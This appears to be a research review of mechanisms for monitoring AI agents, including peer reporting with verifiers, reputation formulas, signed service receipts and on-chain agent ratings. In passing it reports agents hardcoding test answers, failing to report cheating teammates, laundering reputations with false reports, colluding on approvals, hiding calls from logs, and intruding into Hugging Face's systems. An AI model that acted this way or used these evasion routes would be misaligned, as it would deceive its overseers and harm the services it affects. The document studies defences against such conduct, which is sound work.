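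In Checked, a second language model examines each report before the platform acts on it. This runtime verifier receives the rules, the target's visible actions from the last three rounds and the reporter's reason. It does not receive the target's private reasoning, which a real platform would probably not have either. It outputs 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 for an uncertain case and 0 for no violation, and only a 1 leads to removal. Ye and Steinhardt used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, because a large one would cost too much at scale.

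Under Checked, a true report removes the violator if the verifier recognises the violation, and a false report has no effect if the verifier rejects it. But a false reporter can try again in the next round without penalty, while the platform pays for every check. If the verifier wrongly confirmed 10% of false reports, independently each time, ten false reports against the same innocent agent would have a 65% chance of getting it removed.

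Backfire stops these repeated attempts by removing the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report. In the same example, a liar gets one attempt, with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of being removed. But the rule also removes honest reporters when the verifier fails to recognise a real violation. If it missed 20% of real violations, an honest agent that filed five true reports would have only a 33% chance of surviving all five. Saying nothing would be safer, as it was for the cheated buyer who had to pay a fee to complain under CONFESS.

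RepVote reduces a false reporter's influence instead of removing it. Each agent has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier confirmed and f the number it rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the target once that score reaches 2/3. A newcomer's report is therefore enough to start a check. If the verifier confirms the violation, the platform removes the target, and everyone who contributed to the suspicion gains reputation. If it finds none, they all lose reputation. The suspicion score then returns to zero.

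One rejected report lowers a newcomer's reputation to 1/2, so its next report needs support from another agent to start a check. But the suspicion score accumulates, so a persistent liar could presumably reach the threshold alone by reporting the same target again.

### Why a fixed penalty leaves a resting point

RepVote is vulnerable to an agent that mixes false reports with true ones, a tactic Ye and Steinhardt call laundering. If the verifier rejects a share p of an agent's reports, the agent's reputation approaches 1 − p. The agent can therefore keep its reputation above 2/3 indefinitely as long as fewer than one in three of its reports is false.

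One remedy is to count each rejected report k times, which changes the reputation to

(2 + v) / (3 + v + kf)

After n reports, v is about (1 − p)n and f is about pn. When n is large, the 2 and the 3 hardly matter and n cancels out, which leaves

(1 − p) / (1 − p + kp) = (1 − p) / (1 + (k − 1)p)

If the penalty for a false report is three times the credit for a true one, k is 3. An agent whose reports are half false then settles at 0.5/2 = 0.25, however many more it files. It doesn't fall to zero because the credit from true reports and the penalty for false ones grow at the same pace, so their ratio stops changing. An agent can stay above 2/3 if fewer than one in seven of its reports is false. Ye and Steinhardt used this formula as a step in their argument and did not test it as a separate mechanism.

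EscRepVote, the mechanism they tested instead, makes each false report cost more than the one before. The first counts 3 times, the second 6 times and the third 9 times, so f false reports add 3f(f + 1)/2 to the denominator:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2)

For any constant share of false reports above zero, the numerator grows in proportion to n and the denominator in proportion to n², so the reputation tends to zero. The next table shows this for an agent half of whose reports are false.

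| Reports filed | RepVote | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under EscRepVote, an agent needs 6 true reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three. If it files 300 reports and must never fall below 2/3, it can include up to 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under the fixed triple penalty and 9 under EscRepVote. To include that many, it has to build up credit with true reports before it starts lying.

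The same arithmetic also lowers the reputation of honest agents that make mistakes. If the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation under EscRepVote falls below 2/3 after about 120 reports and then also tends to zero. This has little effect over 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would gradually give less weight to its most active honest reporters. The platform would probably have to let old mistakes expire, which agents can already escape if they are able to change names.

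### What the mechanisms achieved

Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents each mechanism removed, but not how many violations occurred under it. Removing an agent ends its violations, but the experiments don't show whether the remaining agents behaved better. Those agents had little information to respond to, since they saw a list of removed agents after each round but never learned who had reported whom or whose reports the verifier had rejected. The reputations filtered reports but could hardly deter false ones, because a false reporter could not see its reputation fall.

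The main score compares the share of violators removed with the share of innocent agents removed as the rounds go by. Random removal would score 1, and a score of 2 roughly means that a mechanism removed violators at twice the rate of innocent agents. The table gives the average and the lowest of the 12 published scores, one for each combination of environment and type of bad agent, and the verifier's average token use relative to Checked.

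| Mechanism | Average score | Lowest score | Verifier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.36 | 0.74 | None |
| Checked | 2.17 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Backfire | 3.03 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| RepVote | 2.58 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.77 | 0.99 |

Backfire had the highest average because it did very well against agents instructed to abuse the reports, which file so many false ones that it soon removes them. But it did worse than random removal against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment. In the social environment with agents told only to win, Backfire and EscRepVote ended up removing the same share of violators, but Backfire removed about twice the share of innocent agents. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

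The savings on verification were less impressive. EscRepVote used up to 37% fewer tokens than Checked in eight combinations, but up to 71% more in the other four. The average saving was only about 1%, possibly because agents that survive longer file more reports.

EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of the 12 combinations, but scores varied widely between runs. Against fine-tuned agents in the social environment, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs in the main experiment and 3.40 over four runs in a separate test with the same penalty. That difference is larger than EscRepVote's lead in the main experiment, where RepVote scored 2.30. The prompts also never told agents to launder their reputations, so the algebra is stronger evidence against RepVote than these results are.

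### Violations that nobody reports

All of these mechanisms take effect only after a report. In early trials of the chatbot environment, agents rarely considered reporting an opponent, even when its answer clearly broke the rules. Ye and Steinhardt therefore added a reminder to consider reporting, so their results provide little evidence of how often agents would report unprompted.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) offers a better measure of whether agents report each other. Teams of three agents received coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass every test. In some teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the team chat that it had hardcoded the expected answer to make its own tests pass. Only 29% of the agents mentioned this cheating in their final report to the user. When agents were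 told that a human auditor reviewed the chat, 31% did, not a significant difference.

Reporting rates varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their reports, and the other five models in 0% to 20%. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, but only about 38% of the agents that read the message reported the cheating. The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated on their own tasks. An agent that has just cheated may have a reason not to draw attention to a teammate that did the same, though the experiment did not test this.

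In the deterrence condition, r is the chance that a witness reports truthfully. These results suggest that r is about 0.9 for the Claude models and at most 0.2 for the others, in a case where the cheat had openly confessed. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 20, deterrence requires r to be above 0.5 even if the counterparty sees everything.

A model's willingness to report misconduct can also change during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tracks a model through training in a scenario where agents playing engineers face a doctored safety report. At every stage, at least 99% of them refused to sign it. The share that also reported it to the regulator fell from 68% to between 36% and 38%, and later returned to 68%. A platform that relies on agents as witnesses would need to test reporting separately from refusal, because agents that refuse to take part in misconduct may not report it.

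### What agents pay to check a teammate

An agent can also check a teammate's work itself if it is willing to spend the resources. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how much agents spent on such checks in a series of escape games. Each of four agents knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if someone submits all four answers correctly. An agent starts each game with four coins and can spend one to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong submission kills the agent that made it. If nobody submits in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random.

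Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth follows a script, so Chen can decide when it gives a wrong answer. The others are not told about errors and have to infer them from conflicting answers or a failed submission. The table shows how many checks the three agents bought per game, excluding games in which the partner's answer was wrong.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only |
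|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a partner that was always right, the four more capable models bought roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks than they did without memory. When the partner made a mistake in the first game, this reduction was smaller for Opus and GPT-5.1 and disappeared for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen writes that checking after an early failure settled well above the level for a reliable partner, but Sonnet checked both partners almost equally often. Sonnet's checks did rise, to 2.87 per game, when the partner failed twice after three correct games.

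The models also differed in whom they checked after the early mistake. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7% without memory. The two Claude models kept aiming about a quarter of theirs at that partner, so most of their checks went to teammates that had made no mistake. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that failed in the first two games, but only 24% at one that failed in the first and fifth.

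q can fall far once a partner has a good record, since the three GPT-5.1 agents together bought less than one check every two games. An agent could behave well until the checks stop and then cheat at little risk, much as a launderer files its true reports first.

More checking did not bring better results in this game. Across the conditions in which the partner sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought 5.61 checks per game and 44% of its agents survived, while GPT-5.1 bought 1.87 and 84% survived. Flash's agents died in 99% of cases because nobody had submitted an answer. But the game penalizes hesitation by design, and Flash may be a weaker player, so more of its agents might not have survived with fewer checks. Chen also ran only five series per model with a reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

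Checks are of little use if the checker approves the work regardless. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found that agents that had learned to approve each other's unverified work often kept doing so after being told that the reward for it had stopped.

### How much depends on the verifier

Among Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms, only Naive removes an agent on a peer's report alone. Adding the verifier raises the average score from 1.36 to 2.17, and adding EscRepVote's reputations raises it to 2.76. By this rough measure, the verifier alone accounts for a little over half of the improvement. The rest also depends on the verifier, because an agent's reputation only counts how often the verifier agreed with that agent. If the verifier regularly misses one kind of violation, agents that notice and report that kind will lose influence.

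It is harder to say how much the peers' reports help in choosing whom to check. The platform already holds every post, answer and catch, so it could have the verifier examine agents at random instead of waiting for reports, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test this. The scores for Naive, which relies on reports alone, give some indication. With fine-tuned bad agents, Naive scored 3.14 in fishing but only 1.33 in the social environment and 1.10 in the chatbot one, which is little better than random removal.

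The peers in these environments help find violations but give the platform little evidence it doesn't already have. A competitor on the social platform sees only posts that the platform can also read, whereas the customer in the refund example has a bank statement. The competitor can add a reason to its report, but a persuasive false reason might mislead a small verifier. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not model attacks on the verifier.

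This arrangement is limited in detecting deceptive advertising because neither the reporter nor the runtime verifier receives the description of the product that another agent is advertising. If a post makes a false claim about the product, they can judge only whether it sounds deceptive. A buyer who had used the product might recognize the claim as false, but the simulated users only vote on posts.

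Other designs have no such verifier. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) presents ALIGN, in which agents build reputations through open-ended messages about each other instead of numerical scores. These messages can explain what an agent did and why it was wrong, but they are secondhand information to anyone who wasn't there.

In an older proposal, *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018), agents pay a token to post and earn tokens by finding posts that break the rules. The proposal avoids disputed reports by assuming that reporters can prove a violation and that anyone can check the proof almost instantly. A false accusation therefore fails at once, and reporters need no reputation.

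Even then, Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rules deliberately. Monitors earn tokens only when they find a violation, so they would have no reason to look if there were none. The designer instead chooses a small share of bad posts to tolerate, and the reward for finding one rises as that share falls, from 20 tokens at 5% to 100 tokens at 1%. If a bad post is worth twice as much to its author as a good one, checking half of all posts removes the advantage of breaking the rules. The mechanism requires violations that are easy to prove, such as a copied image that anyone can compare with the original.

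## Receipts signed by the service an agent calls: the Sello proposal

Alechina and colleagues could assume that violations are easy to prove because an offending post stays where anyone can inspect it. A refund leaves no public trace. The payment service received the agent's call, but months later it may have deleted its record or have a reason to deny what happened. The service could prevent both problems by signing a receipt for each call at the time. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for such receipts, called Sello. The paper is a draft by one independent researcher, dated May 30, 2026. Sello has a reference implementation, but no services use it.

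The agent's own log can't replace receipts signed by the service, because a dishonest operator or a hijacker can falsify it. Figuera compares Sello to Apple's Find My network. An AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its position in encrypted form, and only the tag's owner can decrypt the reports. In Sello, the agent is like the tag, and the services it calls are like the iPhones.

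### One refund, step by step

The shop first creates a public key and a private key, and keeps the private one. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message to the shop, but decrypting it requires the private key.

The agent needs an authorisation token to call the payment service. The token's issuer includes the shop's public key and the addresses of the logs to use, then signs the whole token. If the agent or its operator swapped in another key, the signature would no longer match and the service would refuse the token.

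When the agent requests a $120 refund, the payment service checks the token, makes the payment and writes a short receipt. The receipt contains the type of action, the time, the outcome (success, error or denied), and a hash of the request and of the response. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of data. Anyone with the data can compute the same hash, but nobody can feasibly find different data that produces it.

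The service then encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key so that only the shop can decrypt it. It signs the encrypted result with its own private key, which lets the shop check that the receipt came from the payment service and hasn't been altered since.

Next, the service sends the sealed receipt to a public log, where services can add entries but nobody can change one unnoticed. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until only one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The log's operator can prove that a log with a million entries contains a receipt by supplying only about 20 hashes, from which the shop can recompute the root. Independent witnesses also sign the root, so the operator cannot edit the log and quietly substitute a new root.

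The shop can collect its receipts without help from the agent or the operator. It hashes its copy of the token and searches each log for entries labelled with that hash. For each entry, it checks the proof against the witnessed root, looks up the payment service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

The receipt contains only hashes of the request and response, so the shop needs another source for what the request should have been. If the agent reports a $120 refund but sent $20, the hash of a $120 request won't match the one in the receipt, and the shop knows the report is false. It doesn't learn the real amount unless the service adds it in an optional field. If only the amount is unknown, the shop could try every amount up to $120, to the cent, and find the match within 12,000 attempts.

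All this depends on an honest token issuer. Figuera assumes that an attacker has neither the services' signing keys nor the shop's private key, but doesn't mention the issuer's key. An operator that could issue tokens itself could put its own public key in one, and then the shop couldn't read the receipts.

Someone who steals the payment service's signing key can forge receipts until the registry lists the key as revoked. The shop then rejects any receipt that entered the log after the revocation. The shop uses the log's timestamp because the thief can write any time into the receipt itself. The shop still accepts forgeries that entered the log between the theft and the revocation. Backdating the revocation to the theft would invalidate those forgeries, but also the service's genuine receipts from that period.

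### What each part adds and what it costs

Figuera argues that such a protocol needs four properties: the receiving service signs the receipt, only the owner can read it, a public log holds it, and the owner can find it without the operator's help. Because the service signs the receipt, the record doesn't depend on the agent or its operator. Encryption makes it safe to publish the receipts, which would otherwise show competitors the shop's refunds. If the service kept the receipts itself, it could later delete an embarrassing one. Without a way to search by token, the shop would have to ask the operator which services the agent had called. Each receipt covers one call by one agent, so following a job through several agents would require additional, linked records.

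The log still reveals which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token, so an observer can count how often an agent calls its payment service. Every service the agent calls receives the token, and anyone who holds the token can find all the receipts that share it. If the agent uses the same token everywhere, each service can see which other services the agent called.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and lists none of them as using signatures from the receiving service. This may overstate the difference, since Figuera also writes that in one of them, Signet, the called server signs its responses with its own key.

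The cryptography takes little computing time. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. A receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request. A service that handled 1,000 calls a second would use a little under half of one processor core to create receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. However, these tests used a simulated log inside the same program, so they leave out network delays, and they involved no real agents or services. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background. This avoids delaying the agent, but a service that crashes after answering may never submit the receipt.

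### Missing receipts

The refund produces a receipt, but a fraud check against the shop's own files doesn't, because it calls no outside service. An agent can hide a call by using a different token, such as one for its operator's own account with the payment service. The service would still issue a receipt, but the shop wouldn't know which hash to search for.

Figuera suggests that certain services could issue a receipt every few seconds during a session, whether or not the agent called them. A gap in these "heartbeat" receipts would suggest that someone was blocking receipts. Since the operator could block the heartbeats too, services would also send some directly to the owner, which Figuera calls a partial fix. Heartbeats would make a missing refund receipt more informative, but they can't show whether the agent did a check that involves no service.

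The shop has to compare an agent's log with a record the agent does not write to test whether the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls for checking the log against the independent record and the record against the log. With Sello receipts as the independent record, the shop could find any of the following.

| | Shop finds a receipt | Shop finds no receipt |
|---|---|---|
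| Agent reports the call | Both accounts include the call | The agent invented the call, the service issues no receipts, or the receipt went missing |
| Agent does not report the call | The agent left it out, or someone else used its token | No call took place, or neither side recorded it |

Figuera proposes the same comparison and writes that if the agent reports a call that has no receipt, either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. That inference would be unreliable today, because the most likely explanation is that the service doesn't issue receipts.

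A receipt can also go missing between the log and the shop. Each receipt comes with proof that it is in the log, but not that the shop has received every receipt for its token. If the log's operator returned ten receipts out of twenty, all ten would pass every check. The omission may be accidental. Sigstore Rekor, the public log that the first version of Sello uses, may not support searches by token hash without extra software, and the shop might search the wrong log.

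Figuera describes three remedies, none of which the first version includes. The log's operator could sign a statement that the results are complete up to a given entry. Services could send each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding it would require every operator to withhold it. Or the shop could download the entire log and search it locally, which would prevent the operator from withholding results but require handling a lot of data. A single service that handles 1,000 calls a second would add about 40 gigabytes of receipts a day, and the shop might need only a handful of those receipts.

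Linking records in a chain makes gaps easier to detect. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), an authenticator separate from the agent must sign every call that uses a credential. A hash links each record to the one before, and every call carries the latest hash to the service. If someone later removed a record, the chain would no longer match the hashes that the services hold. The authenticator also emits a signed heartbeat, so an administrator who stops it leaves a visible gap. For actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, the owner must still rely on reports from the agent's own software.

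### Dishonest and reluctant services

A valid signature shows that the payment service issued the receipt, not that the refund took place. A service that colludes with the operator can sign for a payment it never made. Figuera proposes comparing services, because an action that involved several of them should have produced a receipt from each. In the refund example, though, the agent calls only the payment service. The customer's bank sees the money arrive but never receives the agent's token, so it issues no receipt. Unless the shop also asks the customer, it has only one observer, and Ben-Porath and Kahneman's guarantee requires two.

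A service could also sign two receipts for the same refund. Sello treats receipts as one event if their times match to the second and their other details are identical, but the service sets the times itself, so it could give each receipt a different time and have one refund count as two.

Honest services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and answers "they wouldn't" when asked why any service would issue receipts. Receipts take little computation, but they give customers signed evidence to use against the service after a mistake. The shop may not need them, since it can usually log in to its payment account and look up the refund. Sello would be more useful when the shop has no account with the service, or when the service might alter its records later.

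Figuera sees three ways this could change, one of which is regulation. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems and makes the organisations that deploy them keep logs for six months. Services could encrypt a second copy of each receipt for a regulator, which could then audit an agent without its owner's cooperation. But the Act's logging duties apply to the AI system and those who deploy it, not to a payment service that the system calls.

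Another possibility is that agents' payment systems pay only services that issue receipts. This would give services an immediate reason to sign receipts, but also a reason to sign them for work they hadn't done. Finally, services that issue receipts might be able to charge more if owners were willing to pay for them.

### Who vouches in other designs

Several designs don't need the service's cooperation because someone else vouches for the agent. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) passes every tool call through a wrapper that hashes the input and output, and a local service signs the result. Small models called audit agents read these receipts and raise an alert if the agent departs from its written instructions. This can cover actions that never reach an outside service, such as a fraud check with one of the shop's own tools. But an operator that runs both the agent and the signer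 can produce whatever receipts it likes.

Gupta's results are hard to rely on because the text and the results table disagree. The text gives a false-alarm rate below 7% and about six seconds to stop a problem after detection, while the table gives 9% and 9.2 seconds. The text also gives a 12.4% improvement in detection time over a simpler log monitor, but the times in the table, 11.9 seconds against 21.8, imply a 45% reduction.

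Ghosh (2026), in *PCM* (proof-carrying messages), also puts the signer on the sender's side but outside the agent's control, for example on a separate machine. In the paper's main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81 and claims that a person, Alice, approved refunds of up to $200 on that order. The signer holds all the keys and records approvals and tool calls in a log the agent can't write to. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message, and the receiving agent can check them without contacting anyone.

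The check marks a claim as proven if a record written by someone other than the agent establishes it, unproven if the agent offers no evidence or only its own report, and failed if the evidence is invalid or contradicts the claim. The records also have to show what Alice approved. Under an early draft of PCM, an agent could name a harmless file-reading task "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite that approval to justify a refund.

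Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real tool runs, of which 712 were lies. PCM accepted 10 of the lies (1.4%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. All 10 relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a test suite's earlier pass, although the code had since changed and the suite had failed. PCM also failed two of 78 honest claims about actions such as reaching a website or approving a request, because the site had answered with an error. Models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and all 712 of the lies, largely because their signatures show who sent a message, which doesn't stop an agent from signing a lie.

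These results probably overstate how well PCM works. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, and revised the protocol after a first run in which it accepted 23 of 687. The tests also assume an honest signer. PCM protects the receiver from an agent that hallucinates or has been hijacked, but a sending company that runs the signer can sign false records. Figuera designed Sello to withstand a dishonest operator, which is why it needs the service to sign receipts. As Ghosh points out, PCM requires nothing from the service, so two companies could adopt it between themselves.

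PCM has a similar problem with missing records, because the sender chooses which ones to attach. A planned version would require the sender to attach every record from the claimed event up to the moment of sending, which adds about 1 KB per record.

Zero-knowledge proofs let an agent prove a fact about a number without revealing the number. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, uses them to show that a client's order is within a limit. In the refund example, the agent could prove that the amount v is at most $200. It first sends a commitment,

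C = vG + rH

where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number that hides v. The agent cannot later pass C off as a commitment to another amount. The receiver subtracts C from 200G to get a commitment to 200 − v, and the agent proves that neither v nor 200 − v is negative. For a refund of $120, the two numbers are 120 and 80. For $500 they are 500 and −300, so the agent can't produce a valid proof. With 32-bit numbers, making the proof takes 6.2 milliseconds and checking it takes 1.0.

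But the proof covers only the number in the commitment, and nothing links that number to the actual payment. An agent that refunds $500 can commit to $120 and give a valid proof. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. The preferred solution is for the system that stores the true amount to make the proof and sign the commitment. For the refund, that system would be the payment service. The proof would hide the amount, but the receiver would still have to trust the service to commit to the correct one.

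Alternatively, the program that makes the proof can run in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that can certify which program is running inside it. Gopalakrishna includes a hash of the commitment in the certificate and a hash of the certificate in the proof, so that an agent can't combine parts from different runs. So far, the only tests used a mock certifying authority whose key anyone can derive. Even a real enclave would certify only the program, not its input data, so the program would also need a secure connection to the payment records.

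The choice of signer matters more for some uses of a receipt than for others. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's operator deposits money in advance to pay for damage, such as the deletion of part of a customer's database. The system's compensation rules depend on who vouches for the evidence. The table applies these rules to the refund and to the designs above.

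| Level | Who vouches | Example | How the claim is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Anyone can check it against public data | A payment on a public blockchain | Automatically, unless someone challenges it |
| L1 | The service provider | A Sello receipt | Automatically, unless someone challenges it |
| L2 | The operator's own tools | Gupta's receipts, or PCM records if the operator runs the signer | By arbitration |
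| L3 | The person making the claim | A customer's complaint | By the contract's default rule |

A Sello receipt would allow automatic payment only if the service added the details of the damage, because the amount can't be calculated from hashes alone. A customer's rating without proof of a transaction would be no stronger evidence than the complaint in the last row.

Automatic settlement also relies on someone to challenge false claims. Suppose the claimant and the challenger each stake $100, the winner takes the loser's stake, and inspecting the claim costs $10. If p is the probability that the claim is false, a challenge pays on average when

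100p − 100(1 − p) − 10 > 0

which means that p must exceed 55%. In a simulation where claimants exaggerated their losses and nobody challenged them, the uncompensated loss was about five times as high as when everyone cooperated.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested their system with a real database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service, but ran all three on one machine under their own control. No outside provider signed the receipts, so the tests produced only L2 receipts. Under the system's rules, claims based on those receipts would have to go to arbitration.

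### Whether services notice

A service can issue receipts automatically without anyone there noticing that an agent has done something wrong. Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, show how much detection can vary.

In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face's security team detected and contained the intrusion itself. The company disclosed it on July 16, three days after the last of the agents' actions that it later reconstructed. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*.

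Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from Hugging Face's own logs and from logs recovered from an outside machine the agents had used. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, describes an investigation aided by an open-source AI model. Elastic Security Labs adds that the safety filters of commercial models had blocked the evidence. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and could work out what had happened, but it was OpenAI that publicly confirmed whose agents they were.

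An earlier episode took much longer to come out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, says that agents took over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers as early as May 13. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, discovered this only after the July intrusion became public. He and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no evidence that they had succeeded in May. Two outside experts agreed that the agents were OpenAI's, one because the activity matched those agents' known behavior.

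OpenAI told Reuters that it had already disclosed the May 13 event and had privately notified Hugging Face of the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller found. The researchers said this activity went beyond what OpenAI had described in its August report. Hugging Face did not comment, so it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed in May. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public, so the services an agent affects can't always rely on its owner or operator to tell them.

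Sello might have helped in May. If Hugging Face had issued receipts, and the tokens for the two accounts had carried their users' keys, the receipts would have gone to those users, who could have checked them and found uploads they had never made. OpenAI would have found nothing by searching for its own tokens. Receipts would have been less useful in July, because an intruder already inside a service's systems can act without making the authorised calls for which Sello issues receipts.

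## Client ratings of AI agents on a public ledger: ERC-8004

Figuera found no services that sign receipts yet, but clients can already rate agents on a public ledger. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for such ratings on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single party can edit. The standard is for agents and clients that have never dealt with each other and have no common platform to vouch for them. The first registries went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026.

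The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links that number to a file describing the agent's services. The number is a token that the agent's owner can sell. The reputation registry stores feedback about the agent. The validation registry would store independent checks of the agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job, but so far it runs only on test networks.

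### Who may rate an agent

In the original draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to leave feedback. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) required the agent to sign this authorisation. The live registry has no such step. Any account can rate any agent, except the accounts of the agent's own owner and operators (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). Quicknode (2026), a blockchain company with an explorer for these records, reports that the registry takes the reviewer's address from the transaction itself. Reviewers therefore cannot post under someone else's address, but they can create new addresses.

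Authorisation would have kept out rivals who had never dealt with the agent and only wanted to damage its score. But an agent can authorise accomplices as easily as customers, and Ethereum warned in the later draft that Sybil attacks would remain possible.

Each record contains a number, optional labels and an optional link to a file with details. The file can include proof of payment, such as a reference to a transaction made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests in digital dollars. The proof is optional because both drafts treat payments as outside the standard's scope. Requiring it would also exclude reviewers who buy nothing, such as a monitor that tests whether an agent's server responds. The registry doesn't check any proof it receives.

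### What reviewers had posted by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record posted up to May 13, 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum. They also downloaded the linked files and gathered data on fees and x402 payments. The three chains had 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. Reviewers had still posted about 155,300 feedback records.

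| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records with no payment proof or task reference | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
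| Median fee to post one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Much of this feedback probably didn't come from customers. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so a customer could not have found their services through the registry. During the study period, only 6.2% of Base's reviewers sent anyone a payment of the kind x402 uses. Some of the others may still have been customers who paid in a different way or from another wallet.

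### How reliable the Sybil flag is

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay its first fee. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent each reviewer that currency, who had first funded the sender, and so on. They flagged groups of reviewers whose money led back to the same source, including groups that spanned several blockchains.

Wallets with the same first funder don't necessarily have the same operator. A cryptocurrency exchange may be the first to fund thousands of unrelated customers, and a platform may pay its users' first fees. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns, but they give no false-positive rate and don't discuss exchange wallets. The flag can also miss Sybils because it excludes money that came through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet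 gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never sent another transaction.

The behavior of some groups strongly suggests coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. A very large share of the flagged reviewers would also have to be independent to change the overall picture. Even if a third of those on Base were, about 60% of all reviewers there would still be Sybils.

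The evidence that these groups were selling praise is weaker. Xiong and colleagues recalculated the scores of agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback, leaving out the flagged records. The median change was a fall of 11 points on Ethereum but a rise of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Thousands of identical scores of 70 look more like the output of an automated rating program than an attempt to promote anyone. Either way, clients are misled if they mistake one party's opinion for the opinions of 20 independent reviewers.

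The feedback that remains after removing flagged reviewers may not come from customers. On Ethereum, none of it cites a payment or a task, because all 40 records with a payment proof or a task reference came from flagged reviewers.

### What a trustworthy score would require

A client's software can query the reputation registry for an agent's average score. Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions the average must meet to be trustworthy when someone is trying to manipulate it, and find that it meets none of them.

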